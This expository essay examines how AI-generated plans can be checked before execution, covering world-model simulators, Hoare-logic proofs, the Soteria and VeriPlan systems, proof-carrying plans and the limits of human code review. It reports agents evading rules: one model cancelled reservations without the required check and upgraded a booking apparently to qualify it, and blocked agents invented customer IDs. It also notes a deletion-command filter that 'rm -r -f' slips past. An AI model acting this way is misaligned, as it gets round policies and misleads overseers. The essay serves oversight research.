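A missing precondition often shows up during the run, when a step fails. A missing effect can be worse for the company, because all five steps may succeed and nobody may notice a problem until customers have stopped paying.

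The table also omits actions by anyone outside the plan. If a customer places an order after step 1 and before step 2, the order exists only on the old server, and step 4 deletes it. Validators can account for some outside events. Howey, Long and Fox did this in *Validating plans with exogenous events* for events that follow from physical processes nobody controls. They still describe the result as validity "with respect to the domain model", so somebody has to add the processes to the model first.

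A rehearsal on a spare copy of the machines is better in one respect, because the real software produces its side effects whether or not anyone has listed them. If the administrator has also copied the invoice program, it will disappear during the rehearsal, but someone still has to notice that it is gone. However, the spare copy has no customers placing orders.

### Simulators that learn to predict

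For most jobs, nobody has written out the preconditions and effects of each action. Researchers have therefore tried using language models as world models, by giving them the current state and an action and asking what happens next. These models encode a good deal of information about boats and servers that no hand-written table contains. But each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so an early mistake affects every later prediction.

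If each prediction is right with probability *p*, and no mistake ever corrects itself, a simulation of *t* steps is right throughout with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99 per cent per step, that is 82 per cent for twenty steps but only 37 per cent for a hundred. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. The number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to *s* is about

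ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

If errors are independent, a simulator that predicts each step with 99 per cent accuracy has an even chance of getting every step of a 69-step plan right. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance with a 693-step plan. Small improvements to a good simulator therefore greatly increase the length of plan it can handle.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same from step to step. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them had the correct total in fewer than half of the runs within 15 turns. Their accuracy on individual turns also fell. When the researchers planted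 more mistakes in the earlier answers, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn. Adding numbers is much simpler than predicting the state of a company's servers, but both require a model to keep track of a changing state.

Video simulators also drift. *PAN* (2025) reports tests in which every model became less consistent as the simulation went on. Cosmos-2 had the best score in the first round of actions, 93.0, but ended at 63.9.

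To avoid this problem, a language model can write a simulator instead of predicting each state itself. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared the two approaches in three small invented worlds, such as a software team with a backlog of work and a number of bugs. For the first approach, a model turned the world's rules into a program once, and the program then made all the predictions. Over 24 runs of twenty steps, the program was exactly right in all 24, while the model predicting states itself was exactly right in none. In the software-team world, the model made its first mistake at step 2.3 on average, based on only three runs.

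The models were small enough to run on ordinary consumer hardware, and larger ones would probably have lasted longer. A correct program doesn't drift, but a program is correct only if someone stated the rules correctly and the model translated them correctly. Schwoebel and colleagues accepted a program only if it ran without error and met certain declared conditions. When a particularly weak model wrote the code, every program passed these checks, but none was correct in all its branches. An incorrect program will make the same mistake every time the reviewer runs it.

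### Replaying simulated successes

A more direct way to test a fixed plan is to have an agent complete a task in the simulator, record its actions, and then repeat them unchanged in the real environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Word to World* with three text games and a mock online shop. They trained a fairly small language model on tens of thousands of recorded runs from each environment and used it as the simulator for seven agents.

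| Environment | Next state predicted exactly | Agents' success when working in the real environment | Success of action lists from the simulator, replayed in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

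In the games, which have a limited set of fixed rules, the replayed lists succeeded nearly as often as the agents did when they played directly. (The figure of 70.6 per cent for TextWorld understates the simulator's accuracy, since it counts a correct state described in different words as an error.) In the shop, the replayed lists succeeded about a third less often than the agents did when they worked there directly. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shop's varied search results, which the simulator could not guess. When they supplied real search results at the start, the replayed lists of one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 56 per cent of its normal success rate to nearly 100 per cent.

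A simulator that has not been trained on the environment can be very inaccurate. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, also used ALFWorld, but only prompted a language model to simulate the game. The agent succeeded in 97 per cent of its simulated tasks. When the researchers replayed its actions in the real game, 3 per cent succeeded. The agent was capable of the tasks, since it succeeded in 93 per cent of them when it worked in the real game from the start.

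In one failure that Long and colleagues describe, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with the command "put", which ALFWorld doesn't support (the valid command is "move"). The simulator replied that the box was in place, and all its later replies were consistent with that. In the real game, the agent was still holding the box. If the simulator made this mistake often, it could account for much of the fall from 97 to 3 per cent, which looks to me too steep to come from small errors building up gradually.

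The researchers then gave the simulator a book of rules and examples compiled from 40 recorded runs, along with a separate record of the current state. Simulated success fell to 88 per cent and replay success rose to 85 per cent, so the better simulator passed fewer plans. The same change helped less in SciWorld, where replay success rose from 45 to 60 per cent, while 87.5 per cent of tasks still succeeded in the simulator.

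A reviewer who watches a simulation may not notice a mistake like the one with the tissues, because the replies look fine. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested how well seven language models could predict both the reply to an action and the new state. For actions that changed the state, GPT-5.4 gave the right reply 75.7 per cent of the time but the right new state only 22.7 per cent of the time. Four of the other six models had gaps of 41 to 60 percentage points between the two. The models answered without extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. Even so, a reviewer would benefit from asking for the predicted state after each step as well as the on-screen messages.

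*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews remedies for accumulating error and concludes that several help but none eliminates it. One remedy is to keep returning to observed evidence instead of relying on a single long prediction. An agent can do this as it works, but the simulation of a fixed plan must finish before any step runs, so it has no new observations to use.

An imperfect simulator can still prevent some mistakes. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and cannot be undone, so Li and colleagues had their agents simulate each purchase first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. All seven agents completed more tasks with this check. The gain was usually a few percentage points (GPT-5 went from 51 to 53 per cent with up to two checks), though GPT-4-turbo went from 18 to 33 per cent. Allowing more checks did not reliably increase the gain.

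### What a pass is worth

A plan that passes a simulation is acceptable in the model, given the assumed starting state. It will also work on the real machines if the starting state is as described, the model is right about each step, nobody interferes, and the executor runs the same list of steps as the simulator.

To simulate a fixed plan from a known start, the model has to be right only about the states the plan passes through. An agent's simulator has to be right about far more, because the agent might end up in any of a huge number of situations. The server plan requires five predictions, which the administrator can check one by one. Before accepting the fourth, the administrator can ask whoever set up the old server what else runs on it.

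A failed simulation needs the same treatment. If the simulator stops at step 1 because the new server is recorded as full, the plan may be bad, or somebody may have cleared the disk last week without updating the record.

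## Proving that a plan obeys stated rules

The simulation of the server plan assumed a database of 40 gigabytes and a new server with 100 gigabytes free, so its result holds only for those two numbers. A proof can use variables instead, with *d* for the size of the database and *f* for the free space. If *f* ≥ *d*, the copy in step 1 fits. This reasoning covers every pair of sizes, including pairs nobody would have thought to simulate.

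A proof covers every run that the model allows, while a simulation covers only the runs that somebody chose to simulate. If a plan is a fixed list of steps and its starting state is fully known, the model allows only one run, so a pass from VAL is already a proof. Separate proofs are worth the effort when a plan depends on unknown quantities or contains branches. A plan with ten successive yes-or-no branches can run in 1,024 ways, and the fault may occur in only one of them. Neither a proof nor a simulation covers anything the model leaves out, such as the old server's invoice program.

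A proof also requires a specification, which is a rule about acceptable plans or outcomes that a program can check. For example, a program can check "delete a server only if the website does not read from it", whereas "don't delete anything important" is too vague.

### From one step to the whole plan

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a way to prove things about programs one step at a time. Its basic unit is the Hoare triple:

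{*P*} step {*Q*}

This means that if *P* is true before the step, *Q* is true after it. For step 1 of the server plan, the triple is

{both servers are running and *f* ≥ *d*} copy the database {both servers are running and the new one holds the database}

Two triples join up if the first step leaves true whatever the second step needs. Suppose that {*P*} A {*Q*} and {*R*} B {*S*} both hold, and that *Q* implies *R*. Then

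{*P*} A, then B {*S*}

holds as well. *Q* can contain more than *R* does. Step 1 leaves both servers running, for example, although step 2 needs only the new one.

After step 1 of the server plan, the new server holds the database, as step 2 requires. After step 2, the website reads from the new server. Step 3 changes neither fact. Together, the two facts imply the precondition of step 4, so the administrator can delete the old server, and the same reasoning continues to the goal.

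Suppose company policy forbids deleting a server until its copy matches the original. No step compares the two, so the facts known before step 4, the deletion, no longer imply its precondition, and the proof fails there. To fix the proof, we can add a step that compares them and stops the plan if they differ.

### An airline cancellation

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to plans that language models write. The system, also called Soteria, is for jobs that a model does by calling tools, which are functions that look up, book or cancel things in a database, or read and write files.

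Each tool has a contract, which is a Hoare triple for that tool. A payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it will return a confirmation number. A contract covers a single call, but much of an airline's policy concerns the order of calls. Soteria therefore also uses policy rules about the whole sequence. One of them, put into words, is:

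Every call that cancels a reservation comes after a call that checked the same reservation for flown flights and found none.

Another rule requires a refund amount to come from data returned by an earlier lookup of the reservation, so that the model can't invent the figure.

A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the written policy and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause and correct the draft. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

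The planner, also a language model, writes each plan in a small programming language. A plan moves from stage to stage, making at most one call per move, and conditions decide which stage comes next. Unlike a fixed list, these plans contain branches, but they have no loops and every branch exists before the first call, so a program can examine all of them.

The paper's main example is the request "Cancel reservation RES123". The policy allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking (the full policy has some exceptions), and only after the check for flown flights. A faulty plan for this request goes as follows:

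| Stage | What happens | What must be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | The plan fetches the reservation | Whatever the lookup contract guarantees about the reservation |
| Check age | It works out the hours since booking | The same, plus the contract's guarantee about the number of hours |
| Check rules | It goes to "cancel" if the hours are 24 or fewer, and otherwise to "not permitted" | The same, plus hours ≤ 24 on one branch and hours > 24 on the other |
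| Cancel | It cancels the reservation | The same as on the first branch, plus the guarantee of the cancellation contract |

The right-hand column is what He, Desai and colleagues call the symbolic state. It describes every reservation that could reach that point in the plan. Soteria computes it by taking what was true at the previous stage and adding the branch condition and whatever the call guarantees. Where two branches meet again, one branch's description or the other's must be true.

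Soteria first checks every call against its contract. The symbolic state just before the call must imply the call's precondition, just as *Q* had to imply *R*.

It also checks that the plan can make progress. Each stage must be reachable by at least one booking, and the conditions for leaving a stage must cover every case. The example passes because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the planner had written "fewer than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have met neither condition, and simulating the plan with bookings 12 and 26 hours old would not have revealed the gap.

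To check the policy rules, Soteria logs the calls along each path and tests the rules where the path ends. On the path through "cancel", the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights. The rule requires an earlier check that found no flown flights, so it is false on this path, and Soteria rejects the plan. Dafny, the program that does the proving, reports which rule failed, and the planner gets up to eight more attempts. A corrected plan must run the check first and reach "cancel" only if the check found no flown flights.

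A simulation could easily have passed the faulty plan if it used a 12-hour-old booking with no flown flights, which the airline was willing to cancel. Scoring a run by its outcome misses the same fault. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini, working without Soteria, cancelled two reservations without checking for flown flights, after upgrading one of them to business class, apparently to make it eligible. The run still got full marks on the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) because the database ended up as expected.

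### When the executor leaves the plan

He, Desai and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 that mostly involved files and documents. They compared it with an agent that only had the written policy and with three systems that check each call as it comes. With Soteria, every task in every run conformed to the rules. The highest conformance rate among the alternatives was 93 per cent.

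The models also completed more tasks without breaking a rule. On the shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did this 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 46.5 per cent under the best alternative. Much of that gain seems to have come from guiding the model rather than from stopping it from breaking rules. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. When a task required a change, it made the kind the customer had asked for only 57 per cent of the time.

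The gains were smaller elsewhere. On the file and document tasks, no model succeeded more than 19 per cent of the time with Soteria. Without any safeguards, Opus completed 30.2 per cent of them, although it broke a rule in more than half of those. When the researchers repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria succeeded 50.8 per cent of the time on average and the best rival 48.0 per cent, a difference that could well be due to chance.

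Soteria also includes a monitor, which operates during the run. To find out how much each part contributes, He, Desai and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks completed without a violation (GPT, Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 | 44%, 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 24 | 46%, 32% |
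| With verification and reusable sub-plans | 12 | 22 | 50%, 38% |
| With all of these and the monitor | 0 | 0 | 60%, 62% |

Verification alone cut violations only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini. These drops may be due to chance, since the count had a standard deviation of about four across repeated runs without safeguards. Having a plan at all may have mattered more for GPT-5.4-mini, which committed 29 violations without a plan and 13 with one. Gemini committed 25 without a plan and 27 with one.

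The proof did so little because it covers only the plan, which the executor may not follow. In these tests, the executor was a language model. Soteria shows the model the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, but the model still chooses its own calls. It can skip the check for flown flights even if someone has proved that the plan includes it.

Incomplete proofs are another possible cause. When a plan still fails some checks after the last retry, Soteria goes ahead with the best version it has. This became rare with reusable sub-plans, ready-made procedures for jobs such as cancelling or refunding. Soteria verifies each sub-plan once and then treats it like a tool with a contract, so proving a larger plan doesn't require checking the sub-plan's steps again. With GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans shortened the typical plan from 11 stages to 8 and raised the share of plans that passed every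 check from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68. If nearly all the plans in the test without the monitor were also verified, the executor must have caused most of that test's 12 violations.

The monitor looks at each call just before it happens, adds it to the record of calls so far, and blocks it if the result would break a rule. If an executor tries to cancel too early, it gets a message to check for flown flights first. Blocking can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a test in which a safeguard stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block they tried other unsafe routes, such as making up a customer's identification number. Under Soteria, a blocked executor can look at the plan for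 a permitted next step, which may be why adding the monitor raised success as well as conformance. The two tests are only loosely comparable because they used different models and tasks.

The 100 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because He, Desai and colleagues scored conformance on the same kind of rules that the monitor enforces. A program that blocks every rule-breaking call should score perfectly on a count of broken rules, even when the plan is poor. The score shows that the monitor works, but not whether the rules express what the airline wants.

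Some rules are hard to enforce by blocking steps, because they concern what must happen later. One file rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Writing the file doesn't break this rule, so there is no reason to block it. A monitor can detect a violation only at the end, whereas a check of the whole plan can confirm in advance that every path includes reading the file back. For the server plan, a company might require that anyone who gives an outsider access later withdraws it. Step 5 doesn't break this rule when it runs, but a reviewer with the complete list can see that no later step withdraws the auditor's access.

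Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the executor can make only the calls that the plan allows at that stage. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. When the plan reaches the cancellation, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup, while the looser mode used in the main tests permits it. Strict mode is less convenient, but it ensures that what was proved about the plan also holds for the run, as long as the tools behave as their contracts specify.

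### Rules lost in translation

People state their policies in ordinary language, so the policies must be translated into logic before a prover can use them. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck in the field. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL, the planning language that VAL reads, described the same problem as the original text.

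Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *Planetarium*. They gave language models a description of a starting state and a goal in one of three puzzle worlds, including the ball-moving robot whose plans Chen and colleagues had people judge. A program then tested whether the model's PDDL was equivalent to the correct version, even if written differently. GPT-4o scored 24.8 per cent, the bottom of the range, and Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model with extra training on this task, scored 34.2, the top.

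Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent were readable as PDDL and 94.4 per cent described a problem that some plan could solve. But in most cases, a planning program would have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. If a translation omits one ball from the goal, VAL will pass a plan that leaves the ball where it was.

These figures are a poor guide to how often translation goes wrong today. The models date from 2024, and the test used toy worlds. Many of the errors also came from models that ignored the version of the puzzle they were given and added object types from other versions. The models did much better when Zuo and colleagues disregarded these errors. The models were also translating starting states and goals rather than policy rules. For rules in temporal logic, which are closer to Soteria's, Dantas and colleagues cite accuracies between 44.4 and 86.1 per cent, depending on how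 the system dealt with ambiguous wording.

Dantas and colleagues give the 24.8 to 34.2 per cent claim their lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to be substantially different. Seven of their nine main claims have this rating, usually because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area. One person selected the studies for the review, and when three of the team later repeated the search, they found 11 eligible works that it had missed. It is reasonable to conclude that mistranslation is a real problem and that nobody has a good estimate of its size.

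Human checking helps, but it doesn't catch every error in the rules. People had validated Soteria's rules before the tests, but when He, Desai and colleagues audited the results, they found that some rules were wrong and others were missing, and corrected them.

The published list still seems to have gaps. The airline's policy sets compensation at 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one. The printed formula allows either amount, and the next rule requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed, so an agent could pay 100 dollars per passenger for a delay without breaking either rule. Another rule forbids destructive deletion commands but checks only for a few exact strings, such as "rm -rf". On most systems, "rm -r -f reports" deletes the folder just as "rm -rf reports" would, but it matches none of the strings.

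Both gaps would be easy to close once somebody noticed them. Until then, Soteria could verify a plan that exploited either one, and the conformance score would still be 100 per cent.

### Rules from the people who want the plan

Experts write Soteria's rules once for a whole business. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the person who wants a plan state the rules for it. The user types a request, such as a week of meetings, school pickups and tennis lessons, and a language model drafts a plan. Other language-model steps extract the rules from the request and translate them into temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "at some point in the future" and "until". With these operators, a rule can require a cook to mix the meatballs before browning them.

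VeriPlan then translates each rule back into ordinary language, and the user ticks the ones that are right or asks for another attempt. The user also sets how strictly each rule applies, using sliders. A program called a model checker examines every state in the plan and reports any broken rules to the user and the planner. The planner then tries again, up to a total of three attempts. The plans are sequences without branches, so they are closer to fixed plans than Soteria's are.

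The user knows better than any expert which evenings are free, and is well placed to notice a missing rule. But the user approves an English translation of the formula, while the model checker uses the formula itself. If the translation hides an error, the user will approve a rule that the model checker won't check. One of the paper's own templates turns the rule that playtime follows the school pickup into a formula that requires both events but doesn't specify their order. A language model also translates the plan into the model checker's language, so a mistake there could produce a correct verdict on a different plan.

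The paper's own example illustrates another difficulty with the sliders. A family counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. Two of the three possible pairs will quarrel if she leaves them alone together. This is an old river-crossing puzzle in a hospital setting, and she can solve it by taking the relative who quarrels with both others first and later bringing that person back once. In the example, however, the planner's first few attempts fail, and the counsellor lowers the strictness of a rule to 50 per cent so that she can escort two people at once.

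She relaxes a hospital safety protocol, though she didn't need to. The model checker had correctly found faults in particular plans, but that didn't prove that every possible plan would have one. A user who sees several failures in a row may not appreciate the difference. Softening a rule also weakens the check more than a user might expect. VeriPlan notifies the user when a plan breaks a soft rule but still accepts the plan. It also chooses which rules to check at random, favoring stricter ones, so it may not test a soft rule at all.

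Lee and colleagues had twelve people try VeriPlan with and without its various parts. Participants rated the plans' quality, the system's usability and their own satisfaction higher with the full system. Asking people to rate plans is a weaker test of quality than counting errors, since people in other studies trusted flawed plans.

### A proof that comes with the plan

In both systems, the side that receives the plan has to do the checking. The planner could instead supply a proof with the plan, as in proof-carrying code, where a program's producer attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules. The recipient then checks the proof with a small trusted program. Finding a proof can take a long search or a clever idea, but checking one is routine, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. The recipient doesn't need to trust the producer, because an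 invalid proof fails the check.

For the server plan, the planner could write down what is true between each step and the next. The checker would then confirm one Hoare triple per step, plus the links between them. If the planner wrote that the copy matched the original after step 1, the checker would reject the proof because the contract for copying doesn't guarantee a match.

The reviewer still has to trust the checker, the rules and the contracts. Keeping the checker small matters because people can then read it. With Soteria, the reviewer has to trust more software, because Dafny relies on two other large programs and Soteria must also translate each plan into Dafny's language correctly.

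Some AI safety researchers want developers to provide proofs of this kind for powerful AI systems, an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model, a specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system's behaviour meets the specification in that model.

With a proof, the safety of a plan would no longer depend on how well a person reads it, which matters because even the radiotherapy physicists missed many errors. A proof checker is as thorough on the tenth plan as on the first, and confident writing doesn't affect its result. Neither does the planner's intelligence, so people could in principle use a plan from a system they neither understand nor trust. Simpler checks of this type already find faults in real designs. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a program that examined 18 agent workflows before they ran. It found structural defects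 in 27 per cent of them, and 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval.

Critics object that the proof is only as good as the world model. Every guarantee about the server plan holds only if the contracts are true. Somebody who knows a database-copying tool can write a contract for it and test it, but nobody can write down what will be true after a politician reads an email like the one in Armstrong's example of an opaque plan. People would most like guarantees for plans with large effects on economies or public health, and those plans mostly consist of steps like that email.

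Supporters can reply that a contract doesn't have to be exact. It may be impossible to predict how long a copy will take but possible to establish that it will take less than a day, and a proof can use that limit. They can also point out that someone who approves a plan without a proof relies on a world model too, usually an unwritten one. A proof lists its assumptions, so people can dispute them one at a time.

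Both replies are good for narrow jobs, where loose limits are still useful. They help less with the politician. The only defensible contract for him is that he may do anything or nothing, which is too weak to prove that the plan is safe. The dispute is therefore largely about whether important plans have rules that are strong enough to prevent serious harm but weak enough to prove from facts that people can establish. Such rules probably exist for moving a database, but for a plan to change public policy, nobody has shown how to write the model, let alone the proof.

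Soteria may detect a false contract during the run. It compares each tool's result with the contract and stops if they differ, because the proof no longer holds. Stopping at that point does little harm if the tool only looked up a reservation, but it is too late if the tool has deleted the old server.

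## Plans too long to read

A person could have read the plans discussed so far in full. Some small problems, however, have no short plan at all. The Tower of Hanoi is an old puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs on one of them, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. *SmartPlay* (2023), a collection of games for testing language models, includes the usual method:

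1. Move every disc except the largest to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disc to the destination.
3. Move the other discs from the spare peg onto the largest.

Lines 1 and 3 each solve the same puzzle with one disc fewer, so each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disc takes one move, two discs take three, and *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1. No method takes fewer moves, because the largest disc can't move until all the others are on the spare peg, and they then have to be moved on top of it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) credits this result to Frame and Stewart in 1941.

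Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs and 1,048,575 with twenty. A twenty-step plan that branches two ways on every observation also contains 1,048,575 choices, so a plan without branches can be just as long to read.

Machines can already produce plans of this length. An ordinary program can print the moves, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed over a million steps without a mistake. Single models at the time mostly failed with more than five or six discs.

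*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies a simple kind of planning in which the state is a list of conditions, each true or false. With *n* conditions there are 2ⁿ possible states. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, since cutting out the steps in between would make it shorter, so it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) gives an example that reaches this limit, a binary counter, which is in effect a row of *n* switches that can change only in counting order. Turning on all the switches takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

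Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. His method searches for a state halfway through the plan, then splits each half the same way. For a million-step plan, the computer needs to store only about twenty states at once, and it can establish that a plan exists without writing the plan down.

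If actions only make conditions true, the shortest plan has no more steps than there are conditions. Plans become very long when steps have to undo earlier ones. In the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the smallest disc moves 524,288 times. These worst cases don't show that everyday jobs need enormous plans. Everyday plans are often long because they cover many items, such as a company's ten thousand customers.

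### The arithmetic of review

Suppose one step in a hundred is faulty and a reviewer catches nine faults in ten. The chance that a given step has a fault that the reviewer misses is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the steps are independent, the chance that the reviewer misses no faults in a plan of *n* steps is 0.999ⁿ.

| Steps | Chance that no fault survives | Average number of surviving faults | Reading time at 30 seconds a step |
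|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 0.02 | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 10 | 83 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,048,575 | practically zero | 1,049 | 364 days without a break |

A reviewer would need to catch 99.5 per cent of the faults in a thousand-step plan to have a 95 per cent chance of approving it with none left.

Some of the assumptions overstate what a reviewer can do. The physicists who check radiotherapy plans for a living found about 68 per cent of errors. At that rate, a thousand-step plan has only a 4 per cent chance of having no errors left after review. The formula also assumes that the reviewer is as alert in the eightieth hour as in the first, and that thirty seconds is enough to check a step even when it depends on something 600 lines earlier.

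Other assumptions are too pessimistic. A surviving fault may do no damage, or may only cause the executor to stop. One faulty step in a hundred is also a high rate for repetitive work, because a program that handles the first file correctly will usually handle the rest correctly. Faults also tend to come in groups. A planner that misreads a folder's name will repeat the mistake in every step that uses the folder, which gives the reviewer many chances to notice it. For the same average number of faults, grouping also leaves more plans with none, so assuming that faults are independent makes the outlook seem worse than it is.

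Armstrong thought spot checks were about the best option for a plan nobody could follow. Checking 100 of 1,000 steps at random takes fifty minutes. If exactly one step is fatal, the sample has a one in ten chance of including it, however good the reviewer is.

Spot checks are better at detecting a generally poor plan. The sample will include at least one faulty step about 65 per cent of the time if ten of the thousand steps are faulty, and more than 99 per cent of the time if fifty are. But a clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a sample from a plan with 28 faulty steps would still be clean about 5 per cent of the time.

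### What code reviewers miss

The closest evidence on how people handle long plans comes from software. Programmers bundle their changes into a pull request, which colleagues can read and reject before the changes become part of the product, just as a reviewer can reject a plan before any step runs.

A study at Cisco in 2006 covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months, according to its authors' account on CMCrossroads. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020) summarises the results. Reviewers found the most defects per line in changes of fewer than 200 lines. Defects found per hour began to fall above 300 lines and dropped markedly above 500, and the study recommended reviewing at most 400 lines at a time. Smart Bear, the company that ran the study, also made the review software that Cisco's developers used. A more basic problem is that nobody knew how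 many defects the changes contained. Long changes may have fewer defects per line because more of their lines are routine.

Controlled experiments are more convincing. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested 50 participants and also found that reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. For *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues wrote a five-file code change and planted defects in it. Their 106 participants were 64 per cent more likely to detect a defect in the first file than in the last. If attention falls this much within five files, reviewers are unlikely to catch errors at a constant rate over a thousand steps.

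*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7 per cent. If that rate held, twenty extra files would cut the odds to about a sixth of their original level.

The link with later bugs was much weaker. Of the files listed first, 56.7 per cent were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5 per cent of those listed thirtieth. Files that had received more comments were no less likely to be involved in a bug fix. The measure is crude, since it counts more than half of all files, and it probably reflects much besides reviewers' oversights.

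Pull requests of around ten files had the fewest later bugs, while very small and very large ones had more. Rahman and colleagues suggest very small changes may give reviewers too little context. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research that fits this explanation, in which reviewers asked about the code surrounding a change. It also cites a finding that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files.

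Most open-source projects set no fixed limit on the size of a change, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). It quotes one developer who said that beyond 50 lines, "my brain doesn't have the capacity to do a good code review".

### More plans than reviewers

A fast planner can also overload reviewers by producing many plans of modest length. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025 (based on the 564 active for at least three months). The company labelled about 90 per cent of the requests as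 written by AI. The median request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

The number of requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People commented on about 21 per cent of requests, down from 39. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers with twice the load have less time to read each request carefully, though they may still do so before approving one without comment.

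The share of requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He, Agarwal and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid earlier changes did not rise. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a feature there.

The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden large increase in faults serious enough that somebody soon undid the change. It reveals little about faults that developers repaired without reverting anything, or that nobody noticed, and people who read less code have fewer chances to notice faults. He, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and harm to maintainability. Quality may also have held up because the AI wrote sound code or the automated reviewers caught its mistakes. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

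Even a flat revert rate may do little to reassure someone approving plans. A programmer can usually revert a bad code change, but an administrator who has deleted the only copy of a database can't get it back by reverting.

### Long plans with short descriptions

A reader can trust the twenty-disc plan without reading a million moves, because a short proof by induction shows that the three-line method always works. With one disc, the method simply moves it to the destination. Suppose the method works for *n* − 1 discs. With *n* discs, line 1 moves all but the largest to the spare peg, and the largest doesn't restrict these moves because any disc may rest on it. Line 2 moves the largest to the empty destination, and line 3 moves the others onto it, which is legal for the same reason. So the method works for *n* discs, and therefore for any number.

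The proof covers the method, not a particular list of moves. If the planner delivers a list, a program still has to generate the moves from the method and compare them with the list. The executor can instead run the method directly. The plan is still fixed, because the method doesn't depend on the result of any move.

Bäckström and Jonsson investigated which other long plans have usable short forms. One such form uses macros, which are named sequences of steps that may contain other macros. Twenty discs need only 54 macros with three entries each, because the plan repeatedly moves the same small stacks between the same pegs. A program can look up any one step without unpacking the whole plan. To find move 700,000, it uses the macros' lengths to skip the first 524,288 moves, then narrows the search in the same way through at most twenty levels.

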